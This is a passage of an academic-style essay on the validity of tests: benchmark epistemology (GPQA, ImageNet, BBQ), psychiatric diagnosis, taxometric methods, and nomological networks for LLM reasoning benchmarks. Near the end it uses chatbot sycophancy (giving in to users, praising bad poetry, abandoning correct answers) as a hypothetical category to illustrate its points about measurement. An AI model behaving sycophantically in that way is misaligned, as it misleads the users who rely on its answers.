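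Zhao may make this sound too easy. Profits might have risen because a competitor closed, so the company would need a comparison, perhaps between branches that acted on the survey and branches that didn't. Still, a business can hope to answer this question.

Zhao also doubts that measuring only describes what is already there. To count a country's population, officials have to decide how to count tourists, soldiers and people with two homes. In the late 19th century, campaigners argued that wives deserved a share of the family's property because housework was a contribution of labour. Whether to count housework as labour was a different kind of question from which of two rods is longer, but the answer wasn't arbitrary, and it changed what people understood by work. A realist could reply that housework had been labour all along and people were slow to recognise it. Zhao thinks this overlooks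 how much our concept of labour had to change.

Zhao proposes that researchers make stronger claims about a test only as they gather more evidence. They begin by checking whether the test does what its developers want in a given setting, which may be all they need. If they want to use the scores elsewhere, or to explain why several tests all work, they can build a theory, which may refer to constructs or causes. If the theory explains enough, they can then argue that those things exist, as physicists do for particles they can't see. For example, if surveys in hotels, banks and airlines all predicted which customers would come back, a theory of satisfaction might explain why, and its success would be a reason to believe that satisfaction exists.

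Zhao admits that we can learn nothing straightforward about the world from thin validity alone. The proposal also relies on tests having a clear purpose from the start, as entrance exams and customer surveys often do. But people use a general "reasoning" benchmark for many purposes, and it may be unclear what it would have to be useful for.

### What a benchmark score can support

*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) applies the utility view to AI by starting from the claim someone wants to make. One example is GPQA, a set of difficult, expert-written multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Someone might claim, based on a high score, that a model can answer questions of this kind, or that it has a general reasoning ability that extends to fields beyond current human specialisms.

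To support the modest claim, evaluators mainly have to check that the questions cover the three sciences fairly and that the model would do as well on similar questions in other settings. To support the claim about general reasoning, they would also have to show that GPQA scores agree with scores on other reasoning tests and don't just reflect memorisation. This would require a theory of how reasoning relates to other abilities, which Salaudeen and colleagues say AI research doesn't yet have. They don't dismiss the benchmark, because the same scores can still support the modest claim.

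Proponents of the utility view also accept some predictions that have no agreed explanation. If scores on Mathematical Olympiad problems reliably predict scores on textbook linear algebra, people can use the Olympiad scores to make that prediction even while they disagree about whether the model is reasoning or recognising patterns.

In *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026), the logic takes the form of a short formula:

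M(F) ∧ A → I

The scores of a set of models imply the inference someone wants to draw only when combined with further assumptions. Evaluators therefore have to state the inference, work out which assumptions it needs, look for evidence for and against them, and then narrow the inference to what the evidence supports.

Freiesleben and Zezulka work through these steps for ImageNet, a collection of photographs used in a famous computer vision contest. Models had to assign each photograph to one of 1,000 classes, and error rates fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015. Researchers treated this as progress in image classification generally. That conclusion requires a model's error rate on ImageNet to match its error rate on new photographs of the same sort, on other image-classification benchmarks, and on the task of image classification as people understand it.

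When Recht and colleagues collected new photographs by the original method, models did about 11% to 14% worse on them, but the models' ranking stayed the same. Kornblith and colleagues found a nearly identical ranking when they tried 16 models on other image-classification tasks. Absolute scores are less stable than rankings, and even slight distortions of an image can make scores drop sharply.

Whether the contest captured the task itself is partly a conceptual question. Each photograph had one official label, although about a fifth of them could reasonably have had several. A model got full credit if the official label was among its five guesses. For a picture of a miniature schnauzer, a model that guessed "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan" would get full credit. A model that guessed two other kinds of schnauzer and named the objects in the street behind the dog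 would get none.

Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that a model's error rate on ImageNet is a poor guide to how often it will make mistakes on images in general. They think ImageNet's rankings of models are much more trustworthy, and good enough for tracking engineering progress. They reach this conclusion without deciding whether image classification is one ability or many, and they leave open why the rankings carry over so well.

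### Does "valid" just mean "useful"?

Kane's version of the utility view doesn't quite reduce validity to usefulness, though critics make that complaint about the view. For example, a forecaster could predict an unreleased model's reasoning scores from the amount of computation used to train it. Evidence that such forecasts are accurate would support using the amount of computation this way, but not interpreting it as a measure of reasoning, which would need separate evidence.

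The word "validity" can still mislead people. Cizek objects in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use* that testers use it for two incompatible concerns: whether scores mean what someone intends and whether a particular application is defensible. *Whose consensus is it anyway?* adds that many psychometricians still think a valid test is one that measures what it is supposed to measure. But on the official definition, a valid interpretation need not involve measurement.

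Shepard replies that testing experts have taught policymakers, citizens and courts to use "validity" in the broad sense, and can't replace that sense with a narrower technical one. In *Frankenstein's validity monster*, published in the same journal, Borsboom and Wijsen (2016) argue for keeping politics and science separate. Shepard gives a good reason not to change the meaning of a word that courts already rely on, but it doesn't show that the broad sense is better for research. It is also a weaker reason for AI benchmarks, because courts and the public have had much less time to get used to any definition.

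Borsboom's point that an index summarises its parts without measuring anything is harder to answer. A supporter of the utility view can accept it for the Apgar score, since doctors need to know which babies are in danger whether or not we call the score a measurement. But if the score is only a summary, it can't explain the parts it summarises. We can't say a baby is limp because its Apgar score is low, since the limpness is part of what made the score low. Likewise, if a reasoning score is only an index, we can't say that a model solved a puzzle because of its high level of reasoning.

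### Truth, evidence and what a test measures

An interpretation can be strongly supported by evidence and still be false. *Truth and evidence in validity theory* (Borsboom and Markus, 2013) gives the example of phlogiston, a substance that 18th-century chemists thought burning things gave off. The chemists had strong evidence that they could measure it, so on Kane's account their interpretation seems to have been valid, even though phlogiston doesn't exist and nobody ever measured it.

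Kane answered that in many testing situations "talk of Truth seems hollow". A supporter could also say that the phlogiston interpretation was reasonable at the time and lost its support later, which fits Messick's idea that validity changes as evidence comes in. Some practical conclusions also survived. Joseph Priestley's test for phlogiston in the air did help to show whether air was fit to breathe, because it responded to what we now call oxygen. But it is odd to say that the interpretation was valid and then stopped being valid when neither the test nor the air had changed. It seems clearer to say that it was well supported at the time but false.

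A related worry is that a test might pass as valid without anyone knowing what it measures. For example, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) found in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* that ranking models by accuracy on BBQ, a social bias benchmark, gives an order closer to the rankings from reasoning benchmarks than to those from other bias benchmarks. Companies often report no other bias benchmark when they release a model. If a company uses BBQ to show that its model is fair, its argument has to include the claim that better scores mean less bias, and this finding counts against that claim. Kane's method can therefore show that a benchmark's label is doubtful, but it doesn't tell us what BBQ measures instead.

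In *Validity in Psychological Testing and Scientific Realism*, Hood (2009) argues that the discovery view and the utility view could work together. Borsboom explains what would have to exist for a test to measure intelligence, while Messick explains how researchers could find out whether it does. Hood adds that tests can be valid in Borsboom's sense only if some form of scientific realism is true. Freiesleben and Zezulka accept this division of labour and use the argument-based approach because they want to know what we can learn from benchmarks.

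The division works well for claims about measurement. If BBQ is supposed to measure bias, then bias has to exist and affect the scores, and evaluators can collect evidence about this in the way Kane recommends. But the division doesn't settle the dispute about scores that people use without treating them as measurements. On Zhao's account, a customer survey can be valid even if there is no such thing as an amount of satisfaction, while Borsboom would consider the same survey an invalid test of satisfaction, no matter how much money the company made by using it.

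## Keeping validity and utility apart: the case of psychiatric diagnosis

We can call a customer survey useful but not valid. Kendell and Jablensky (2003), in *Distinguishing Between the Validity and Utility of Psychiatric Diagnoses*, recommend making the same distinction in psychiatry. They reserve the word "valid" for diagnoses that match natural boundaries between conditions, and they expect doctors to go on using many diagnoses that don't. They agree with Borsboom that validity depends on what the world is like, but they see no reason to give up a helpful diagnosis because nobody has shown it to be valid.

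Psychiatrists define most disorders by their symptoms, since they rarely know the causes. The American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM) has included explicit criteria for each disorder since its third edition in 1980, and psychiatrists who use them agree much more often on a patient's diagnosis. Agreement isn't enough for validity, since people can also agree on how to apply invalid categories, such as astrological signs.

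### Two routes to validity

Kendell and Jablensky's first route to validity is for syndromes, which are sets of symptoms that tend to occur together. A syndrome is valid if a zone of rarity separates it from neighbouring syndromes and from normality, so that few people fall in between. It can still be valid if there are some intermediate cases. For example, a few people have chromosomes that fit neither the typical male nor the typical female pattern, but they are too uncommon to invalidate the two categories.

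The second route is for conditions that doctors define by something more basic than symptoms, such as a gene or a change in tissue. Such a condition must differ clearly, at that level, from others that cause similar symptoms. Many infections cause fever, headache and a rash, for example, but doctors can tell them apart by the organism responsible.

Down's syndrome passes by the second route, because its defining characteristic is an extra chromosome 21. A small minority of people with the syndrome have only part of the extra chromosome, or have it in only some of their cells. Kendell and Jablensky think the syndrome could probably have passed by the first route too, long before researchers discovered the extra chromosome in 1959. Clinicians rarely had trouble recognising children with the syndrome, so careful measurements of faces and bodies would probably have revealed a gap.

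Schizophrenia has no known defining abnormality, so to count as valid it must be separated from related syndromes by a clear gap. Kendell and Jablensky conclude that it "cannot yet be described" as valid. By 2003, at least one statistical study had distinguished schizophrenia from other syndromes, but most attempts to find gaps between related syndromes had failed, and some regions of the genome linked to bipolar disorder also seemed to contribute to schizophrenia. Most of the research that could settle the question had not been done.

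Later evidence hasn't settled it either. *Psychiatric classifications* (Jablensky, 2016) describes a World Health Organization study that diagnosed schizophrenia using three different definitions. Patients who met all three should have been the purest cases, yet over time they fared no differently from the rest. *Variation and validation* (Schaffner, 2016) cites a more favourable study, in which a statistical analysis placed 85% of patients with the diagnosis in a class that matched the classical description. This suggests that the symptoms belong together, but it doesn't show that few people fall between schizophrenia and neighbouring disorders.

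Kendell and Jablensky make validity depend on boundaries rather than causes, partly because researchers usually work out causes bit by bit, whereas a boundary can be clear much earlier. Pathologists could tell Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease from other brain diseases by the spongy appearance of the tissue before anyone had thought of abnormal prions. Kendell and Jablensky also doubt that a syndrome without a boundary will survive once researchers understand the biology, and it would be strange to call a diagnosis valid and then discard it ten years later. Doctors used to diagnose dropsy, for instance, but now regard the swelling as a sign of several different diseases.

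### Why validity is all-or-nothing and utility comes in degrees

On this account, a diagnosis can't be partly valid, or valid in one hospital and invalid in another, because the boundary either exists or doesn't. Psychiatrists may be unsure whether it exists, but their uncertainty doesn't make the diagnosis partly valid.

The account is less clear-cut than it sounds, because a zone of rarity is a matter of degree. Kendell and Jablensky require intermediate cases to be uncommon compared with typical ones, but they don't say how uncommon, so two psychiatrists could agree on how common each kind of case is and still disagree about whether a syndrome is valid.

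A diagnosis has utility, in their sense, if doctors can learn something non-trivial from it about a patient's prospects or likely response to treatment, or if researchers can derive testable hypotheses from it. How useful it is depends on who is using it and why. On an acute admission ward, staff need to distinguish bipolar disorder from a psychotic state caused by stimulant drugs, partly because the answer affects whether the patient needs long-term medication. In a rehabilitation programme, staff may care more about which residents take their medication and which ones upset the others, so the diagnosis helps them less.

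Validity and utility also differ when a disorder has rival definitions. The DSM-IV (1994) definition of schizophrenia is good for predicting how patients will fare, largely because it requires the illness to have already lasted some time. A much broader definition, covering a "spectrum" of related conditions, is more useful to anyone looking for a highly heritable syndrome. Both definitions can be useful, but they cover different groups of people, so at most one can be valid.

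Robert Spitzer, who led the development of the 1980 edition of the DSM, wrote of "clinical utility (validity)" as if the two were the same. Kendell and Jablensky think that using "valid" to mean little more than "useful" gives diagnoses a scientific respectability they haven't earned.

### Hypertension

High blood pressure shows that a category can be useful without a natural boundary. Blood pressure varies continuously, with no zone of rarity between normal and high readings, so doctors must choose a threshold on practical grounds. In 2017 the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association lowered theirs from 140/90 to 130/80 millimetres of mercury. The new definition alone raised the share of American adults counted as having hypertension from about 32% to about 46%. Doctors can agree on every patient's reading and still disagree about whether the new threshold is a good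 one.

Kendell and Jablensky's rule seems to imply that hypertension is an invalid category, though they don't say so outright. This would be a limited criticism, because a blood pressure monitor still measures something real, and people choose only the line between normal and high. Allen Frances, who chaired the task force that produced DSM-IV, points out in *A report card on the utility of psychiatric diagnosis* (2016) that no clear line separates diabetes or osteoporosis from normal health either.

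### Looking for hidden categories

Kendell and Jablensky complained that few researchers had looked properly for boundaries. Many have now done so with taxometric methods, which are more sensitive than a simple search for gaps. Two distinct groups can overlap so much in their symptoms that no gap is visible, yet still affect how the symptoms vary together.

Suppose researchers measure sleeplessness, hopelessness and loss of appetite in several thousand people. In one common procedure, they rank people by sleeplessness, divide the ranking into slices, and check how strongly hopelessness and loss of appetite are related within each slice. If depressed people form a separate group, the slices at one end contain mostly depressed people and those at the other end mostly people who aren't depressed, so the two symptoms are only weakly related within them. A slice near the middle contains both groups.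 The depressed people in it tend to have more of both symptoms, so the relationship is strong there, and a plot of its strength across the slices has a peak. If depression is a matter of degree, the plot usually has no such peak.

Researchers used to judge these plots by eye. In 2007 John Ruscio and colleagues introduced a more systematic method, in which a computer simulates one set of data with two groups and another with a continuum, matching both to the real data in other respects. An index between 0 and 1 shows which simulation the real plot resembles more. Values below 0.45 support a continuum, values above 0.55 support a category, and values in between are ambiguous.

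Haslam, McGrath and colleagues (2020), in *Dimensions over categories*, combined the studies that had used this index. They found 183 articles with 317 separate findings, each about one trait or disorder in one sample:

| Result | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Continuum | 240 | 75.7% |
| Category | 53 | 16.7% |
| Ambiguous | 24 | 7.6% |

The average value of the index was 0.40. Haslam and colleagues also divided the findings into 17 areas, such as mood disorders, eating disorders and ordinary personality, and none clearly favoured categories. Mental disorders were not significantly more likely to form categories than normal psychological traits were. For psychotic disorders, which include schizophrenia, the average leaned towards a continuum but was too uncertain to rule out a category.

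Older studies without the index favoured a category far more often, in 57.8% of their findings. The difference is largest for schizotypy, a set of unusual beliefs and experiences that psychologists have linked to a vulnerability to schizophrenia. Of 33 older findings on schizotypy, 29 favoured a category, compared with 1 of 11 that used the index. Since the index has performed well on simulated data where the right answer is known, Haslam and colleagues think many of the early categories were spurious.

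Haslam and colleagues doubt that the newer studies are missing disorders that are real categories but rare, because studies of patients, among whom disorders are much more common, gave almost the same average as studies of the general public (0.401 and 0.410).

A few conditions may still be categories, including autism, problem gambling and alcohol use disorder. The evidence is thin, and most of the findings have been independently replicated only once. Haslam and colleagues speculate that many of these categories result from learning, as when gambling turns into a self-sustaining habit. If so, even a real boundary between problem gamblers and everyone else wouldn't mean that the gamblers share a biological disease.

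### From diagnoses to dimensions

If most disorders lie on a continuum, psychiatrists could give patients scores instead of diagnoses. A group of researchers has built such a system, the Hierarchical Taxonomy of Psychopathology, by analyzing statistically which symptoms occur together. In *Are Critiques of DSM/ICD as Devastating for Psychiatric Diagnosis as Some Critics ...*, the psychiatrist Awais Aftab (2023) describes the DSM's categories as coarse approximations to this finer scheme. He also treats the scheme as good evidence that the clusters of symptoms are real, even if their boundaries aren't.

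Scores don't remove the need for decisions, however. In the same 2016 issue of *World Psychiatry* as Jablensky's article, Michael Phillips objects that doctors who use a cut-off to decide whom to treat are back to yes-or-no categories. They also have to cope with a great many combinations. With ten dimensions and one cut-off on each, a patient could be above the cut-off in 1,023 different ways, and researchers would have to find out which treatment suits each of the common ones. (Phillips's own figures for combinations of three or more dimensions are too high, but his point stands.)

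The fifth edition of the DSM, published in 2013, kept its categories and put most dimensional measures in a separate section. The next edition may give these measures more room. *A New and Improved DSM?* (Psychiatric Times, 2026) reports that the American Psychiatric Association plans to keep diagnoses and add biomarkers, the patient's circumstances, and features that cut across diagnoses. Maria Oquendo, who chairs the committee in charge, told reporters that perhaps the most salient criticism of the manual is that it leaves out the causes of disorders (*It's the foundation of psychiatric diagnosis*, KIOS, 2026).

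In the more recent *Psychiatric Diagnosis and the Endgame of Validity*, Aftab says of the search for disease entities behind the syndromes that "we searched and came up empty-handed." He still thinks the diagnoses have some predictive value and give doctors some guidance. He thinks part of the trouble is that psychiatrists go from calling a diagnosis "validated", meaning that some evidence supports it, to calling it "valid", meaning that it is true or real.

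The philosopher Nicholas Zautra raised a newer problem in 2025. Each alternative to the DSM has its own standard of validity, so their supporters can't use validity to decide between them. Zautra suggests comparing them for now by their utility, such as how well they predict the course of an illness and the response to treatment. Kendell and Jablensky's distinction makes such a comparison possible, because researchers can agree about predictions while disagreeing about which classification matches the world.

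### Are validity and utility really separate?

Several psychiatrists and philosophers who replied to Jablensky in *World Psychiatry* thought he had separated validity and utility too sharply. In *Against utility*, Jerome Wakefield argues that the information that makes a diagnosis useful is the same information psychiatrists have always used to validate it. They have long treated a distinctive course or response to a drug as a sign of a distinct disorder. Wakefield says that utility in this sense is partial validity under another name, and that in any other sense it could include whatever people like about a diagnosis, such as whether insurers will pay for it.

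The same evidence can support claims about both utility and validity, though. Suppose a drug helps most patients with one diagnosis and few patients with another. Doctors can use this to choose treatments straight away. Researchers might also take it as a sign that the disorders have different causes, but they could be wrong and the drug would still be just as helpful. Similarly, doctors have good evidence for prescribing drugs for hypertension, but that evidence doesn't show that the diagnostic threshold is a natural boundary.

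Wakefield has a better case against all-or-nothing validity. Two groups of patients may have mostly different underlying problems without a sharp boundary between them. On Kendell and Jablensky's first route, a diagnosis that roughly separates these groups is no more valid than one drawn up at random. Aftab prefers to call the DSM's diagnoses "partially and non-trivially valid", because they capture average differences between groups of patients in genetics, brain imaging and the course of illness.

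Derek Bolton, in *We need science to be useful too*, would drop the distinction between validity and utility. He argues that we say medicine understands the real nature of cholera because its theory lets us predict, treat and prevent the disease. On his view, a valid diagnosis is one that is useful for nearly everything we care about. A defender of the distinction could answer that two diagnoses might be equally useful today even though only one will survive advances in biology. Bolton could reply that surviving means staying useful for longer. This part of the dispute may be about how to describe success, since both sides would want psychiatrists to do the same research.

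In *Utility without validity is useless*, Nassir Ghaemi argues that the distinction has done practical harm. In his view, the DSM's committees gave up on validity and chose categories partly for social and economic reasons, and researchers then spent decades looking for the biology of those categories. He asks why anatomy should correlate with "wishes for insurance reimbursement". But Kendell and Jablensky had already warned against using the categories this way. They thought journals and funding bodies rarely had good reason to insist on the official definition of a syndrome that nobody had shown to be valid, especially in research on causes. They tie utility to context partly because a diagnosis that is useful in a clinic can be useless in a genetics laboratory.

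### Can a category be valid without a sharp boundary?

Wakefield also thinks a zone of rarity is the wrong thing to look for. He cares whether two disorders have different underlying causes, and different causes need not produce a gap in the symptoms. Mental processes depend heavily on each other, so a fault in one can disturb others and make distinct disorders look alike. Kendell had made a similar concession in 1980, when he and a co-author wrote that failing to find a discontinuity could never prove that two conditions were the same.

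Kendell and Jablensky can accept this, because their rule is about when psychiatrists may *call* a syndrome valid. They say schizophrenia has not been shown to be valid, which leaves open that someone will discover a distinct cause for it. Taxometric methods also weaken Wakefield's objection a little, since they can detect some categories whose symptoms overlap, but they can't detect a difference in causes that has no effect on the symptoms researchers measure.

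The objection in Fellowes (2016), *A reappraisal of Kendell and Jablensky's account of validity*, is more fundamental. Most things scientists study have many overlapping causes, and scientists learn about them through idealised models that are only approximately true. Fellowes thinks a diagnosis can be valid in the same way. If many otherwise unrelated symptoms regularly occur together, we can infer that they have common causes, even if the syndrome has no clear boundary. Requiring a zone of rarity might even make a diagnosis less valid, because psychiatrists may have to leave out symptoms it shares with neighbouring diagnoses, and those symptoms could be evidence about its causes.

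This is close to the idea of a property-cluster kind, and it suits psychiatry better than the model of chemical elements does. But symptoms can also occur together because they cause each other. Someone who can't sleep becomes tired, then has trouble concentrating, then falls behind at work and starts to despair. Fellowes's inference to common causes therefore needs some check for this alternative. The inference also leaves open which patients have the disorder, so a doctor making a diagnosis still has to choose a cutoff.

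Kendell and Jablensky's rule is of little use for attributes that come in degrees, such as height or blood pressure, because a zone of rarity can't be the test of whether such an attribute exists. Kendell and Jablensky expected that dimensions might one day replace diagnoses and that people would then have to ask how many dimensions there are and whether they are valid, but they didn't propose a way to answer. Their rule can help someone who wants to divide AI models into those that reason and those that don't, but it can't be used to tell whether a reasoning score measures anything.

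### What carries over to AI evaluation

Suppose a company uses a cut-off score on a test to sort its chatbots into "sycophantic" and "acceptable", and finds that users complain more about the sycophantic ones. The company can accurately call the category "useful for predicting complaints". If it calls the category "valid", readers may conclude that the two groups differ in kind, when the company knows only that one group scored higher and drew more complaints. Kendell and Jablensky ask for the same care with diagnoses, and want any statement about utility to specify who is using the category, in what circumstances and for what purpose.

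Kendell and Jablensky also warn against treating a category as a thing just because it has a name. Once a diagnosis like schizophrenia comes into general use, people start to use it to explain a patient's symptoms, even though those symptoms define it. DSM-IV includes a warning that its categories may not have absolute boundaries. Kendell and Jablensky think this warning has little effect, because people who see a precise definition in an official list assume that it describes a distinct entity. The same can happen when a developer publishes a table of safety results with a row for sycophancy. If someone then says that a model gave in to a user because it is sycophantic, they may only be repeating that it gives in to users.

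The reliance on gaps and correlations carries over less well to chatbots. Psychiatrists depend on them partly because they can't experiment freely on patients, for example by removing one symptom of schizophrenia at will to see which others disappear with it. Researchers can train a chatbot to stop praising bad poetry, check whether it also stops abandoning correct answers, and compare it with an unaltered copy on the same questions.

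A zone of rarity, or shortage of intermediate cases, is also weaker evidence of a natural boundary when the cases are AI models, because companies decide which models exist, whereas psychiatrists don't decide which patients exist. If every chatbot on the market flattered its users either constantly or hardly ever, companies might simply have settled on two ways of training them. Researchers could test this by training new chatbots on mixtures of the two methods. If sycophancy rose smoothly as the share of one method increased, the gap would only reflect what companies had chosen to build. If the new chatbots still fell into two groups whatever the mixture, researchers would have better evidence of a natural boundary than psychiatrists have ever had for schizophrenia.

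## A middle view: a construct is defined by its relations to others

We can't use Kendell and Jablensky's rule about boundaries to determine whether a reasoning score measures anything. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) proposed a way to approach that question in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. They hold that scientists make clear what something is by stating the laws in which it occurs, and they call a connected system of such laws a nomological network. The laws, which can be merely statistical, link constructs to each other or to things people can observe, such as sweating palms.

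On this view, a construct gets its meaning from its place in the network of laws. A beginner learns what a chess bishop is by learning how it moves and captures, not by examining the wood. Cronbach and Meehl think psychologists learn what anxiety is in a similar way, and they admit that nobody can say exactly what it is until psychologists know all the laws that involve it.

### Building a network around a test

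Suppose scores on a new test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. Cronbach and Meehl imagine further results that would help decide. The scores correlate at 0.45 with how tense the students seem to their friends, at 0.55 with how badly painful electric shocks disrupt their thinking, and at 0.68 with an established anxiety questionnaire. They have almost no correlation with social class, career aims or values, but probably would correlate with these if the test measured ambition.

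Psychologists now call these two kinds of result convergent and discriminant evidence. Together they support the claim that the test measures anxiety, provided that the current theory of anxiety explains the correlations the researchers found and doesn't predict any where they found none.

Such results can also set bounds on how much of the variation in a test's scores a construct could explain. Suppose psychologists define creativity as independent of knowledge, and a supposed creativity test correlates at 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Then at least 0.40², or 16%, of the reliable variation in its scores has nothing to do with creativity. If the test also correlates at 0.60 with laboratory puzzles that require some creativity, 0.60², or 36%, is a tentative lower limit for creativity's share. That share would then be between 36% and 84%, though the lower limit doesn't hold if the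 test and the puzzles both measure something else as well.

### When a prediction fails

If a predicted correlation doesn't appear, the test may not measure the construct, the theory may be wrong, or the experiment may have been flawed. The result alone doesn't show which. Cronbach and Meehl recommend considering how much independent support the test and the theory already have, and they compare the decision to a gamble about where further research will be productive.

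When a test disagrees with the judgments first used to support it, psychologists sometimes trust the test. They first trusted Alfred Binet's intelligence scale because its scores tended to agree with teachers' opinions of their pupils. But if a child now has an IQ of 135 and three teachers complain that the child is stupid, psychologists look for something else that might explain the complaints, such as poor study habits, rather than conclude that the test has failed.

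In other cases the theory has to change. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a psychologist who finds that tests of vocabulary, arithmetic, general information and similarities all correlate with each other but not with reaction time. The psychologist decides that intelligence is skill with words. Then a puzzle with coloured blocks, which the examiner explains in mime, turns out to depend heavily on the factor those four tests share, so the psychologist has to revise that definition.

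Each time the psychologist revises the network, the meaning of "intelligence" changes, because the network defines it. Cronbach and Meehl therefore require new data after every revision. Otherwise a researcher could defend any test by rewriting the theory to fit its scores.

### Why AI benchmarks might need networks

*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* applies this approach to language models. Freiesleben thinks the causal definition of validity is too demanding for these models, because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning as an internal attribute rather than just behave as reasoners do. A defender of the definition could reply that people should then stop claiming to measure reasoning in models. Freiesleben finds this too restrictive, since talk of capabilities helps people describe and predict what models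 do whether or not the capabilities exist.

The defender could also say that a capability is just the behaviour. That would leave only a pattern of associations, because a model's answers to one set of problems don't usually cause its answers to another. A nomological network can already describe that pattern.

Freiesleben objects that Kane's approach offers too little help in working out what reasoning is. It requires evaluators to defend the conclusions they draw from a score, but they can't tell whether a reasoning benchmark omits an important part of reasoning without some account of its parts. Kane agrees that claims about theoretical constructs usually need the support of a network of relations to other constructs, so the two approaches can be used together.

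### Reasoning on three levels

For a network that includes reasoning, Freiesleben turns to the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, which many psychologists consider the best-supported theory of its kind. It arranges abilities on three levels:

| Level | Examples |
|---|---|
| General | A general factor, often interpreted as general intelligence |
| Broad capabilities | Reasoning, working memory, processing speed, visual processing, long-term retrieval |
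| Narrow tasks | Continuing a sequence, solving a syllogism, planning several steps ahead |

An evaluator would first settle on the network, then build tests from the bottom up. One item for the sequence task might be 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, which adds one number to the series in Borsboom's Einstein example. The evaluator scores the answer 21 as an error of 0 and any other answer as an error of 1, then averages the errors over many items.

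The evaluator would have to justify the items chosen, which could include series of words, such as "Monday, Wednesday, Friday", as well as numbers. The models shouldn't have seen the answers in training, so a famous number series is a poor choice. A second, independently built sequence benchmark should give similar results.

The reasoning score is a weighted average of the task scores. If a model gets 90% on sequences, 80% on syllogisms and 40% on planning, and the weights are equal, it scores 70% for reasoning. So far this is an index like the Apgar score. The network adds expectations about other capabilities. Models with higher reasoning scores should have better working memory, for example, but reasoning scores should be roughly unrelated to emotional intelligence. If these expectations fail, the 70% might still be useful, but the evaluator has less reason to call it a measure of reasoning.

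At the top level, the general factor is meant to explain why people who do well in one broad capability tend to do well in the others. Freiesleben requires only that the capabilities correlate as the theory predicts, not that this factor exists. This leaves the direction of causation unclear. The task scores produce the reasoning score, as in an index, but the general factor would have to help produce the capabilities. Freiesleben can accept this mixture because the network requires only the right correlations, but it won't satisfy anyone who wants to know what causes the scores.

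### Can relations single out one construct?

Borsboom's main objection to networks is that too many things fit them. He calls what psychologists have "nomological sketchwork" and thinks research is more likely to produce a precise network than to start with one. He argues that people should be able to suspect that IQ tests measure intelligence even when they have no network to define the word.

Psychologists may not have properly tried the network approach. Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, complains that few researchers test their measures against a network as Cronbach and Meehl recommended, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are. Freiesleben replies to Borsboom that psychologists have trouble getting the same people to take tests of many constructs, whereas evaluators can easily run extra benchmarks on the same language model.

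This advantage is smaller than it looks. A correlation between two benchmarks describes how scores vary across models, so evaluators need many models as well as many tasks. Models from the same company may share much of their design and training data, and twenty of them don't provide twenty independent cases.

Adding tasks also doesn't help much if the results would fit rival interpretations equally well. If larger models do better at almost everything, the results of another hundred benchmarks may fit both "reasoning" and "size". Evaluators would learn more from a small model trained intensively on varied reasoning problems. If it beat much larger models on new problems, size alone couldn't explain the scores. AI researchers can build such a model when they need one, but psychologists can't control children's development in this way.

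### A human network for a machine

The Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory describes human cognitive abilities, and Freiesleben accepts that reasoning may relate differently to the other abilities of a language model. He would still start with the human theory, partly because people will understand the word "reasoning" in its human sense whatever researchers intend.

One difference that is easy to foresee involves processing speed, which the theory relates to reasoning in people. If a company moves a language model to faster chips, the model gives the same answers sooner but reasons no better. Working memory may be another difference. Freiesleben mentions studies suggesting that a model can score extremely high on reasoning and very low on working memory, which conflicts with the human network.

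When this happens, Freiesleben would often suspect the benchmarks first, because AI researchers are only beginning to validate them properly. That seems sensible for now. But if researchers always blamed the benchmarks, no result could show that the human network doesn't fit machines.

Revising the network also has a drawback. Under Cronbach and Meehl's account, it redefines reasoning, so a high score would no longer support the expectations people bring to the word. Evaluators may have to choose between a network that preserves the familiar meaning and one that fits language models.

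Physicists resolved a similar difficulty with temperature. They measure the temperature of the sun and of the air in a room by different methods. Cronbach and Meehl point out that physicists can treat both as the same quantity because one theory covers both cases. To treat reasoning in people and machines as the same thing, AI researchers would need a comparable theory, and they don't have one yet.

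### If a natural kind is only a stable cluster

So far the network looks like an alternative to natural kinds, but the two ideas come much closer together on a modest account of what a kind is. Slater (2014), in *Natural Kindness*, compares the properties of a kind to a clique of friends. If Peg, Quinn and Ralph are at the mall, then Sarah and Tim are probably there as well. Likewise, if something has several of the properties in a cluster, it probably has most of the others. In slightly simplified notation, Slater's condition is:

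■ [(φ<sub>1</sub>x ⇒ φx) ∧ (φ<sub>2</sub>x ⇒ φx) ∧ …]

Here φx means that x has all or many of the properties in the cluster, and φ<sub>1</sub>x and φ<sub>2</sub>x mean that x has different parts of the cluster. The arrow means "makes it probable that", and the square means that these connections would still hold under any relevant change in circumstances.

Since Slater requires no mechanism behind the cluster, up quarks can be a kind. They all have the same charge, spin and mass, and it may be a basic law that these properties go together. Doctors and conservationists can also rely on a species' properties for their own purposes, even if natural selection is slowly splitting the species.

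Now suppose models that do well on sequences and syllogisms nearly always plan well too, and this remains true as companies build new models by new methods. Cronbach and Meehl could say that the network's predictions have been confirmed. On Slater's account, the same results would be evidence that strong reasoners form a natural kind, even if reasoning comes in degrees and any cut-off for "strong" is a matter of choice.

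Much of the dispute between the discovery view and the utility view would then disappear, because the same category would reflect a pattern in the world and be justified by the inferences it allows. Slater also lets each discipline decide which changes in circumstances matter. An engineer choosing between existing chatbots might need less stability than a researcher trying to predict how an entirely new design will behave.

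A single table of scores would not be enough evidence, though. If several abilities occur together in today's models, that shows only that they are cliquish. To show that the cluster is stable, researchers would have to study models that differ in relevant ways.

### What a stricter realist would still miss

We can't easily decide which differences matter without some idea of what holds the cluster together. Kendig and Grey (2019), in *Can the Epistemic Value of Natural Kinds Be Explained Independently of Their Metaphysics?*, illustrate this with the Portuguese man o' war. It looks like a jellyfish but is a colony of specialised organisms, and it lacks the nerve net that coordinates a jellyfish's body. Someone who assumed that only a nerve net could hold the animal's properties together would wrongly conclude that those properties don't form a stable cluster. Researchers who judge language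 models by a theory of human abilities could make the same mistake.

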